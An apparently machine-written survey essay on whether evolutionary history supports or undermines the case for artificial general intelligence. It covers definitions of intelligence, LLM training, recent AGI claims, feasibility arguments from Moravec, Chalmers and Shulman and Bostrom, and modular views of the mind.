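# Evolutionary accounts of intelligence and the case for and against machine general intelligence

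## What intelligence means in biology and in claims about machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task. Researchers disagree about how broad this ability has to be, whether it includes physical tasks, how quickly the machine should learn, and whether general intelligence is a single property. Evolution is relevant because it produced every mind that existed before computers. Some people take that history as proof that ordinary matter can be intelligent when suitably arranged, which gives them a reason to expect intelligent machines. Others think the same history gives reason to doubt that a computer program could have what animals have.

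### Intelligence in animals

Natural selection happens whenever individuals in a population differ in ways that affect how many of their offspring survive, and the offspring inherit some of those differences. Over many generations the helpful variants become common without anyone planning it. An adaptation is a trait that is present because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce, so a trait can be useful without being an adaptation. Humans read fluently, for example, but writing is only about five thousand years old and until recently most people could not read. Reading must therefore draw on abilities that spread for other reasons. Much of the later argument depends on whether human generality is itself an adaptation or, like reading, a by-product of several adaptations.

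Biologists use "intelligence" in at least three senses. In one, an animal is intelligent to the extent that its mind handles the problems its species faces. Clark's nutcracker, a crow-like bird of the mountains of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in thousands of small caches and finds many of them again months later, which few humans could do without notes. In this sense it makes little sense to ask whether the nutcracker is cleverer than a bat, since each does well at problems the other never meets. "Doing well" is also hard to define. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that if survival or number of offspring were the test, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

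Other biologists reserve the word "intelligence" for flexible responses to new situations. In the 1920s, people in England began to notice tits, small woodland birds, opening the caps of milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream, though their ancestors had never encountered milk bottles. Researchers have searched journals for reports of new behaviour like this, counted them for each group of birds or primates, and corrected for how closely people have watched each group. The counts are a rough guide at best, because a species that lives near people has more new things to try, and a bold species may innovate more than a timid one that learns just as well.

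Intelligence can also mean a general ability on which individuals or species differ. Researchers look for it with a test battery, giving the same animals several different tasks, such as a maze, a choice between smells and a search for hidden food, and checking whether the animals that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Humans who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistic called the general factor, or g. Legg and Hutter point out that an experimenter cannot tell an animal what its goal is and has to guide it with rewards, which makes it hard to separate learning what the task is from solving it. They add that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a low score may show only that the test did not suit the animal.

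### Definitions for machines

A machine has no ancestral way of life, so people who want to measure its intelligence have to decide what it should be good at. Legg and Hutter give the most sweeping answer. From a survey of expert definitions they distil one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn it into mathematics. An agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person, takes actions in an environment; the environment returns observations and a number, the reward, that shows how well things are going. Almost any game or problem fits this scheme. The agent's universal intelligence is

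$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, that is, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward;
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
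- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum, and it halves with each extra bit of description.

If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, success in the first counts 1,024 times as much. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and a sum cannot treat them all equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a sensible person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

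Deep Blue, IBM's specialised chess computer, scores very low on this measure. It gets almost full reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which action has produced the best rewards after each observation. The program takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It could never play decent chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere.

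The measure is hard to use in practice because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a usable test from it is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even ten bits can change a weight a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This seems right for animals, since the environments that mattered to the nutcracker's ancestors were the ones they lived in, simple or not. The bird would score near the top of the scale if nearly all the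 weight were on a mountain forest in winter, but Legg and Hutter admit that no one knows what even humans would score when the weight is spread over every computable world.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any amount of it with built-in knowledge or practice data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program gives no such evidence, since its programmers may have done the thinking. Chollet therefore controls for priors (what the system has before it starts), experience (how much it practises) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test differs from the practice). If two systems have similar priors and similar practice, the one that ends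 up with more skill is the more intelligent. His ARC puzzles and the later *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) games, which count the actions a player needs, are attempts to test this efficiency.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks intelligence should not be measured on an absolute scale. He compares minds to human bodies, which evolved for life on the savanna and can also swim across lakes and climb mountains, but would fail almost everywhere in the universe. People easily find a nearly shortest route around a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Chollet therefore treats generality as a matter of degree within a range of tasks, and thinks the human range is the only one anyone can sensibly use at present. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and others have questioned it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence*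 (2024) raises doubts about whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds the concern that the tests may end up measuring an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The most common definitions in public argument are based on the range of human tasks a machine can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt the tests that psychologists use on people and group them into ten equally weighted areas, such as reading and writing, mathematics and working memory. They deliberately leave out physical skills. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. A Google DeepMind scheme compares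 machines with people skilled at each task. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI under this scheme has to beat the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The 2025 update of DeepMind's paper still put current systems one level lower, at "emerging".

### How a large language model learns

These disputes centre on large language models (LLMs), which, because of how they are trained, can count as intelligent under one definition but not another. Engineers start with a network that contains billions of adjustable numbers, initially set at random. They feed it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts all the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words.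 Predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, some knowledge of chemistry helps in finishing a sentence about a chemical reaction. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts an early result in which a model with 175 billion of these numbers could take on a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training.

After this stage, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Engineers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reward. In reward training, the model makes several attempts at a task, and people or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly, score them. The training program then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After that the numbers normally stay fixed, so what a user tells the model can affect the rest of the conversation but does not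 change the network.

Judged by breadth, GPT-5 did well in 2025, far better than any earlier kind of program would have. By Chollet's standard it may rank low, because it gained its skills by reading vastly more text than any person reads in a lifetime. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports the same complaint from Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up. Bach says a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet. Which verdict the machine gets depends on whether we count the amount of material it needed to learn from and, in the comparison with humans, how much of evolution's work we count as part of human learning.

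### Four claims about machines

Arguments from evolution may support or undermine four separate claims, and people often defend one with evidence for another. The first and most modest is that a machine could have general intelligence at all. The second is that engineers can build such a machine with feasible effort. This does not follow from the first, because a possible machine might still need more computing or time than anyone will ever have. The third is that general intelligence is one real property. If it is a loose name for many abilities, a machine might match people on some and never on others, and there would be no moment at which general intelligence arrived. The fourth is that present systems already have general intelligence.

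A person can consistently accept some of these and reject others. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, evidently thinks AGI is feasible but not yet here. He now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and he lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the missing pieces. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

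The most careful case that AGI is already here is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026), who work across philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and require both breadth across domains and depth within them. They first reject requirements that no individual human meets. According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability. In their view, much of what people associate with intelligence is only what humans happen to have evolved.

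Chen and colleagues then argue that machines should be judged as people judge one another, by conversation and problem-solving rather than by looking inside their heads. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, for which Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they do not require because hardly any human achieves it. They judge that the best LLMs have met the first two.

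Most of their replies to objections point to a person or an imagined being that has the same limitation and is still intelligent. They note that people have false memories, just as models make things up. They argue that a model needs neither a body nor its own goals to be intelligent, because most people would call a disembodied alien that communicated by radio intelligent, and an oracle that only answers questions could be intelligent too. To the complaint about the quantity of training text, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply rejects Chollet's definition outright, so it will not persuade readers who accept that definition. The tiers as Johnson lists them also leave out storing new long-term memories, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero.

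Philosophers raised further objections in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the commentary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without any intelligence, so behaviour alone can never settle the matter. He thinks it reasonable to consider everything we know about where the behaviour came from. A silicon-based alien would presumably have evolved, which he thinks would make it much more plausible to infer intelligence from its behaviour than from that of an engineered system. Kenny Easwaran focused instead on the assumption by Chen and colleagues that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nothing does, calling it coherent but too far from most discussion of AI. But that view concerns whether general intelligence is one real property,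 and evolutionary evidence may well bear on that question.

*Nature* itself also published a reply, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026). Vannacci grants that AGI may be possible in principle but says that the known mechanism of LLMs is enough to explain what they do, without any appeal to understanding. He thinks that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully account for. This standard looks too strict, because a complete account of a person's neurons would presumably explain everything the person does, and few would conclude that the person was not intelligent. The mechanism may also be less well known than Vannacci suggests. Engineers know the training procedure, but Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says that there is still no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged from it. Maudlin's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on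 Vannacci's standard, only on the premise that a system's origin is evidence about what the system is.

### Four readings of the evolutionary record

People interpret the evolutionary record in four main ways when they assess these claims. Some argue that since evolution produced general intelligence from ordinary matter without planning, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Others hold that evolution built minds as collections of separate adaptations, each for its own kind of problem, so there is no single general intelligence for a machine to acquire. A third group holds that intelligence depends on being alive, with a body that senses, acts and has to keep itself going. A fourth attributes human generality less to the individual brain than to a long childhood and to culture, through which people learn skills and knowledge that earlier generations built up.

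## The case that evolution shows intelligence can be built

Few scientists dispute that human brains are made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else, or that a long process of copying, variation and selection produced them without a designer. People who see evolution as support for machine intelligence usually start from there. If matter arranged in one way can think, it is hard to see a general reason why people could not arrange other matter to think too. This argument is only about what is possible. Most of the disagreement begins when people use it to support claims about what engineers can do or have already done.

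### The proof of possibility

Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, gives a recent version of the argument that combines biology with physics. He starts from the biological point that evolution was unguided. If nothing outside the process added information or steered it, then every part of how people think came from physical parts, one small step at a time. He then adds causal closure, the principle from physics that only things described by the laws of physics can affect the physical world. A non-physical mind that moved even one neuron would add energy or momentum from nowhere and break some of the best-tested laws in physics.

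Masley then combines the two points. If thinking depends on some non-physical ingredient, natural selection could have used it only if it affected bodies strongly enough for genes that exploited it to spread. Light affects bodies this strongly, which is why eyes evolved, but physicists also detect light easily. The non-physical ingredient would have to be strong enough for selection to exploit yet too weak for any physics experiment to have detected, which would be a strange coincidence.

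A few people do reject the physical premise. In *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, Coyne (2026) criticises a magazine article about one of them, Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University. According to the article, Levin thinks that biological phenomena originate in a Platonic realm of abstract forms, like those some philosophers believe in for mathematics. Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, objects that it is unclear how such a realm would operate, and says that biologists have not been quick to agree. Even if Levin were right, this would not obviously count against intelligent machines, because nothing in the view as Coyne reports it would stop forms that can shape an embryo from also shaping a computer.

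Other critics accept that the brain is physical but doubt that a computer could do what it does. Chalmers (2010) lists the best-known of them in *The Singularity*. The philosopher J. R. Lucas started from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argued that people can see that such statements are true and so cannot be machines that follow rules. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thinking does not consist of following explicit rules.

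Chalmers thinks all these objections fail, but he also argues that even if they succeed, an artificial mind need not be an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right, engineers would have to build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain, and nothing in Penrose's argument shows that they could not. This reply preserves the claim that a machine could be intelligent by counting any artificial system as a machine, so it is less reassuring about programs running on ordinary chips.

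To extend the case to ordinary chips, Chalmers uses what he calls the emulation argument. He first claims that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions obey laws. He then claims that people will eventually be able to simulate this machine closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves, and that such a simulation would be an artificial intelligence. The argument depends on the assumption that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That may well be true, but it is a claim about physics and computing. Evolution is no evidence for it, because every intelligent thing evolution has produced so far is living tissue.

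Chalmers sets aside, without fully answering, an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a system could behave exactly as a person does and still lack understanding or consciousness. He proposes measuring intelligence purely by behaviour for this argument, because a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious or understood anything. This is reasonable for a forecast, but it doesn't answer Maudlin's worry that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is really intelligent, since it defines intelligence as behaviour. Masley's argument is limited in a similar way, since it counts only against non-physical ingredients that have effects. Chalmers himself is best known for arguing that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, and he still expects intelligent machines.

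Human evolution therefore shows that at least one kind of physical system has human intelligence and that it arose without a designer. Anyone who says that machines cannot be intelligent because matter cannot think has to explain why humans are not a counterexample. Human evolution does not show whether an intelligent system has to be alive, how many other arrangements of matter would work, or whether anyone could find one in a reasonable time.

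Most of this case would hold however brains had come about. If a god had designed the human brain and built it out of ordinary atoms, it would still prove that an arrangement of atoms can think. Evolutionary history adds that a process with no foresight was enough to produce one. This is evidence about how difficult intelligence is to build, which is why the argument about feasibility starts from evolution.

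### Flight and the argument from feasibility

While at Stanford, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that evolution and engineering face the same limits. He says we should not expect to find a device in nature if it is too difficult for our technology to build, so designing something as good as what we do find there cannot be impossibly hard.

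Moravec's reason is that both processes are searches. Each tries many possibilities, keeps the best and combines successes from different lines. Searching is hard because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. A device with 30 parts and ten options for each has $10^{30}$ possible designs, far more than anyone could try. But if a designer can settle the parts in ten groups of three, each group takes at most 1,000 trials and the whole device takes about 10,000, plus some overall planning. Moravec thinks evolution worked this way, building proteins from amino acids, cells from proteins, and so on up to animals. The result is probably less efficient than the best possible design, but the search finishes. Engineers also work in stages, and they have advantages that evolution lacked, such as the ability to exchange ideas and predict how a simple design will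 turn out before they build it.

Moravec then compares intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly long before people managed it. For Moravec, the main lesson was that flight depends on power. Samuel Langley's steam-driven aircraft struggled because the engine was too weak for its weight, but with enough power, he says, even a shingle will fly. Once people had bad aeroplanes to experiment with, they could work out the finer points of aerodynamics, and within a few decades they had far surpassed the birds. He thought that AI in the 1970s was stuck at Langley's stage, with computers up to a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that the gap could close in ten years.

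No human-level machine appeared in the 1980s. A colleague had already doubted Moravec's argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to a paper of Moravec's from the same year. The colleague was apparently the AI pioneer John McCarthy, since the file carries his initials. He objected that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then current. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. So he agreed with Moravec that the goal was feasible, but disagreed about what was missing. Later events partly support both views. Today's language models need amounts of computing that no one had in 1976, but they also depend on methods that researchers had not yet made to work.

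The comparison with flight is still popular because it answers one kind of pessimism well. People built aeroplanes despite objections that might have sounded sensible at the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic from before the aeroplane who points out that nobody knows how birds soar so far without flapping or steer without crashing. The sceptic adds that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so inventors may need a similar process of trial and error, adjusting their plans after every round of crashes. Someone who says that the brain is too complex or mysterious for engineers to match may be making the same mistake.

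Flight is a single case, and people remember it because it worked. Evolution also produced bacteria, which are vastly simpler than brains and appeared early in the history of life, yet biologists have tried for decades to make a living cell from raw chemicals and found it extremely hard. Moravec's principle may survive this, since extremely hard does not mean impossible, but then it is little help in predicting timing. The result of a comparison also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared two animals and ten machines on two measures of flight, as part of a study of how engineers perform against evolution when both have solved the same problem. Its researchers note that they could have measured many other abilities, including turning, hovering and landing. An airliner carries more than a goose, for example, but cannot land on a pond.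 Whether the flight comparison is a sound argument or only encouragement depends on what else flying and thinking have in common, which needs a separate test.

Chalmers puts the feasibility argument into a short form, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reproduce. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and without miracles.
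2. If evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Hardly anyone who accepts modern biology will deny the claim about evolution, so the argument depends almost entirely on the step from evolution to people. How bold that step is depends on what "before long" means. Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers takes it to mean "within centuries", which makes the step easier to accept. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though it would surprise him within three decades. He disagreed with Moravec about the main obstacle, which he thought was software, and he believed no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also adds the condition that nothing prevents people from using their abilities, as a nuclear war or a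 decision not to build such machines might. The argument is about what people could do and is not a prediction that they will do it.

### Two ways to fill in the missing step

Shulman and Bostrom ask why success by evolution should tell us anything about success by engineers. They find two possible answers and set each out as an argument of its own. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution is a clue to how hard the problem is, whatever method engineers end up using:

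1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If they do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

Here, "non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom consider the alternative that workable designs are so rare that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever produces such intelligence. Even then, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and see that evolution had produced them. Because of this observation selection effect, our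 existence alone cannot show that intelligence was non-hard. Other evidence may show it, such as how often clever animals evolved separately, and Shulman and Bostrom think this evidence gives the premise perhaps moderate support.

Even if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, the argument still has to show that engineers can produce it too. Someone might be confident of this because human problem-solving keeps improving, or because AI researchers seem good at finding clever new methods. That confidence may be justified, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Otherwise the argument assumes a large part of what it is supposed to prove.

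The evolutionary argument is also unnecessary for people who are very confident in engineers. If engineers are inventive enough to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, they will build intelligent machines however hard intelligence was to evolve. The argument is therefore useful only to people who believe that engineers are at least roughly as good as blind selection at finding designs for minds, but who are not so sure of engineers that they would expect success anyway.

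There are some good reasons to hold that middle position. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which natural selection is a wasteful method of producing intelligence:

- It does not select for intelligence alone. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring than a duller one.
- In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before its ability to learn has had time to pay off.
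- Much of selection goes into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- The same lethal mutations keep occurring, generation after generation.
- A population can get stuck with a design that is better than all its near neighbours but worse than something quite different.

An engineer could avoid all of these, and would not have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells energy, since computers run on electricity. But to select for intelligence directly, an engineer needs a way to score it. Chollet's criticism of tests that reward skill gained from extra training data or built-in knowledge suggests that this is difficult. With the wrong score, a search may efficiently find systems that score well but are not intelligent.

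The most direct outside evidence is the record of AI itself, such as the rise in scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. People who find this progress convincing have what Shulman and Bostrom asked for in 2012, but they may no longer need evolution, because they are now predicting future machines from existing ones. Evolution remains useful to them mainly as a reply to critics who say that there must be a ceiling below human level. Evolution got past any such ceiling, at least with neurons, so these critics have to explain why engineers could not.

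Shulman and Bostrom's other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, relies on computing power and tries to do without optimism about clever engineers. An evolutionary or genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate programs, scores each on some task using a fitness function, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Nobody has to understand why the winners work. The argument keeps the first two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence and that this was non-hard. It adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that went into human intelligence. If so, people could get intelligence in roughly the way nature did.

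The new premise has the advantage that anyone can check it with arithmetic. However, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward rerun would stay out of reach even after another century of steady doubling in computer speed. They expect that a well-designed search could avoid much of this work by cutting the kinds of waste just listed, but they find no good way to estimate how much, and they doubt it would be enough.

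A sceptic might add that the programs would have to evolve in a realistic world, and that simulating one would take far more computation still. Shulman and Bostrom answer that the best environment for evolving abstract reasoning is probably very different from the savanna or the sea, and that a designed series of problems, each a bit harder than the last, might work better. This seems plausible for reasoning, but it is less convincing to anyone who thinks intelligence has to begin with coping with a physical world.

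Machine intelligence could still be feasible even if the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails. As Shulman and Bostrom say, human evolution implies that this kind of search is one route to intelligence, and leaves open whether there are easier ones. Engineers made language models by directly correcting a network's errors, rather than by breeding networks for millions of generations. But without the argument from evolutionary algorithms, supporters have to return to the argument from problem difficulty, which depends on a judgement about what engineers can do that the facts of evolution don't settle.

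### Agüera y Arcas and the continuity of life and machines

Both versions treat evolution and engineering as separate processes and use the success of one as evidence about the other. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who founded its Paradigms of Intelligence group, thinks they are one process. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that intelligence is prediction, that it does not depend on what the predictor is made of, and that it runs without a break from the first self-copying molecules to modern AI. The Poggio Lab at MIT, introducing one of his talks, says he believes language models have real intelligence rather than an imitation of it. Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, quotes the opening of the book, where Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that few mainstream authors call AI "real" intelligence and says that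 he does.

If he is right, the evolutionary record supports the stronger claim that present systems already have intelligence, though not necessarily at the human level or across the human range.

The argument starts with the idea that life computes. Harvard Law School's 2025 announcement of a discussion of the book *What Is Intelligence?* traces this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested around 1950 that general computation is at the heart of any living system. To build a copy of itself, a thing needs a stored description of itself and machinery that can read the description and carry it out. It must also copy the description so that its offspring can reproduce. Reading and carrying out stored instructions is what a computer does. Cells do something similar with DNA, which they read as instructions for making proteins and copy when they divide.

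To explain how such simple computing could grow into brains, Agüera y Arcas relies heavily on symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into a new one. The standard example is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of our cells' energy and descends from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell. According to the Berggruen Institute's *What Is Life?*, he holds that computation evolves through such symbiotic relationships and becomes more complex over time. He applies the same account to simple organisms, brains, societies and AI.

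All these are supposed to have prediction in common. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is in effect predicting that the concentration will keep rising in the same direction. Some neuroscientists think that brains evolved to predict, and a language model learns by predicting the next word. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *What Is Intelligence?*, some AI researchers were shocked when a network trained this way seemed to acquire general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas sees less reason for surprise, because in his view intelligence has always been prediction.

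He and his colleagues also have an experiment on how life might begin, which they report in *Computational Life* (2024). They wanted to know whether programs that copy themselves would appear among random programs if nobody wrote one and nobody rewarded copying. A small reproduction of the experiment, in 300 lines of code, makes the procedure easy to follow. As Feedbagel's *GitHub Repository* describes it, the computer starts with a grid of 240 by 135 programs, or 32,400 in all. Each is a string of 64 random instructions in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. The computer then repeats the following steps:

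1. It takes two neighbouring programs and joins them into one string of 128 instructions.
2. It runs the joined string for a limited number of steps. The instructions can change the string itself, including the half that came from the neighbour.
3. It cuts the string in two again and puts the halves back in the grid.

At first almost nothing interesting happens, because most random programs do nothing useful. Now and then one program overwrites part of another. Eventually a program may appear with a loop that copies its own instructions over its neighbour's half. After the cut, both programs contain the loop, and each can copy itself over the next program it is paired with. Copies soon spread through the population, and natural selection begins without a fitness function, as variants that copy better tend to displace the others.

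In the original experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs tended to arise in several simple languages. This could happen even when the researchers added no random mutations, because the programs altered one another. Self-copying programs are also possible in one very minimal language, but none had appeared there.

The result is interesting for the study of life's origins because it shows that selection can begin in a population that started out random. But a string of 64 instructions that overwrites its neighbour is nowhere near as intelligent as the rat in a maze, let alone a person. The programs succeed by copying themselves, and nothing in the set-up rewards learning a task or anticipating an event. The researchers also supplied a computer that never fails and a language with loops and instructions that can copy. These choices seem to matter, since nothing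 happened in one of the languages. And because everything in the experiment was computation from the start, the result cannot show that living cells are computers too. That claim has to rest on von Neumann's reasoning and on what biologists know about cells.

The main objection to Agüera y Arcas is that his definition of intelligence may be too broad to settle the debate. If anything that predicts is intelligent to some degree, then a language model is intelligent, but so is a bacterium, and perhaps a thermostat with a timer. Most people who ask whether AGI has arrived are asking whether machines have the breadth of human intelligence, and they could accept everything he says about prediction and still answer no. A continuous history also does not guarantee that the things at its two ends are alike. Aeroplanes, for example, can fly even though they developed partly out of bicycle-making.

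He can reply that he does not treat all prediction as equal. On his account, a bacterium, a brain and a language model really do differ, because they have built up different amounts of computation. He can also point out that people who held a narrower definition would have expected little from a machine that only predicts words, and that they turned out to be wrong. His theory deserves some credit for that. It supports the claim that predicting can produce a wide range of abilities, at least when the thing to predict is as varied as human writing. It is weaker support for the claim that intelligence simply is prediction, because people who were already intelligent wrote the text, and a model that predicts it well may owe much of its range to them.

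## The case that intelligence is many abilities, not one

Agüera y Arcas sees one process, prediction, running from bacteria to language models. Many people who study animal behaviour see in the same history a large number of separate abilities, each of which evolved because it solved a particular problem. If they are right, "general intelligence" is only a name for a collection of abilities. A machine could have more of those abilities, but it would make little sense to ask how to build one with more general intelligence apart from them.

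### Why selection might produce specialists

An ability spreads by natural selection only if its benefits for survival and reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. Remembering where it stored its food helps a nutcracker survive the winter, but a talent for problems that nutcrackers never meet would not help it raise more chicks. Selection therefore favours solutions to problems that recur every generation, such as finding food or recognising offspring, and a good solution to one of these can spread even if it is useless for everything else.

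The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, as Klotz (2026) notes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* The biologist Dornhaus describes other drawbacks in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*. An animal that has to learn what to eat spends time investigating when it could be eating, and it makes mistakes until it has learned.

Dornhaus illustrates this with two kinds of bee. Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus. They hatch already able to recognise and handle its flowers, so they waste little time and make few mistakes. A young bumble bee may need quite a while to learn what a flower is, but it can learn to feed from almost any flower, and even from the tunnels and mazes that scientists build. The cactus bee does better while its cactus is there, but bumble bees can live in more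 places and presumably cope better with change. Dornhaus expects learning to evolve only where the best behaviour changes too fast for inborn rules to keep up, but predictably enough for an animal to work it out from what it senses.

This reasoning allows for broad learners, such as the bumble bee, but it suggests that an animal's learning will be only as broad as its ancestors' way of life made worthwhile. People who think intelligence is many abilities believe this applies to humans too.

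### Specialised mechanisms and the ecological approach

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the human mind consists of many specialized abilities. They compared it to a Swiss Army knife, which is useful in many situations because it has many different tools. They doubted that a single all-purpose learning mechanism could have kept our ancestors alive, partly because what counts as a mistake differs between problems. For example, preferring whatever is nearby and familiar is sensible when choosing food but not when choosing a mate, because the most familiar people are usually close relatives.

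They also argued that some useful facts are impossible to learn in one lifetime. Children of siblings are more often ill, but nobody in a small band of hunter-gatherers could have seen enough cases to notice. An inborn aversion to mating with siblings can still spread, because people who have it leave more healthy descendants. And an animal that considered every possible action would never finish deciding. With ten options at each of ten steps there are ten billion plans, so something has to narrow them down before the animal starts to think.

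Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to say which ones to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose wrongly. But when the cards stand for drinkers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the teenager. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for catching cheats. Critics reply that the task also changes along with the subject, because people test whether a rule is true in the first puzzle and look for someone breaking it in the second.

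The more theoretical arguments show that a mind cannot start out blank, but not that it needs a separate mechanism for each problem. One learning mechanism with suitable built-in preferences and assumptions might be enough.

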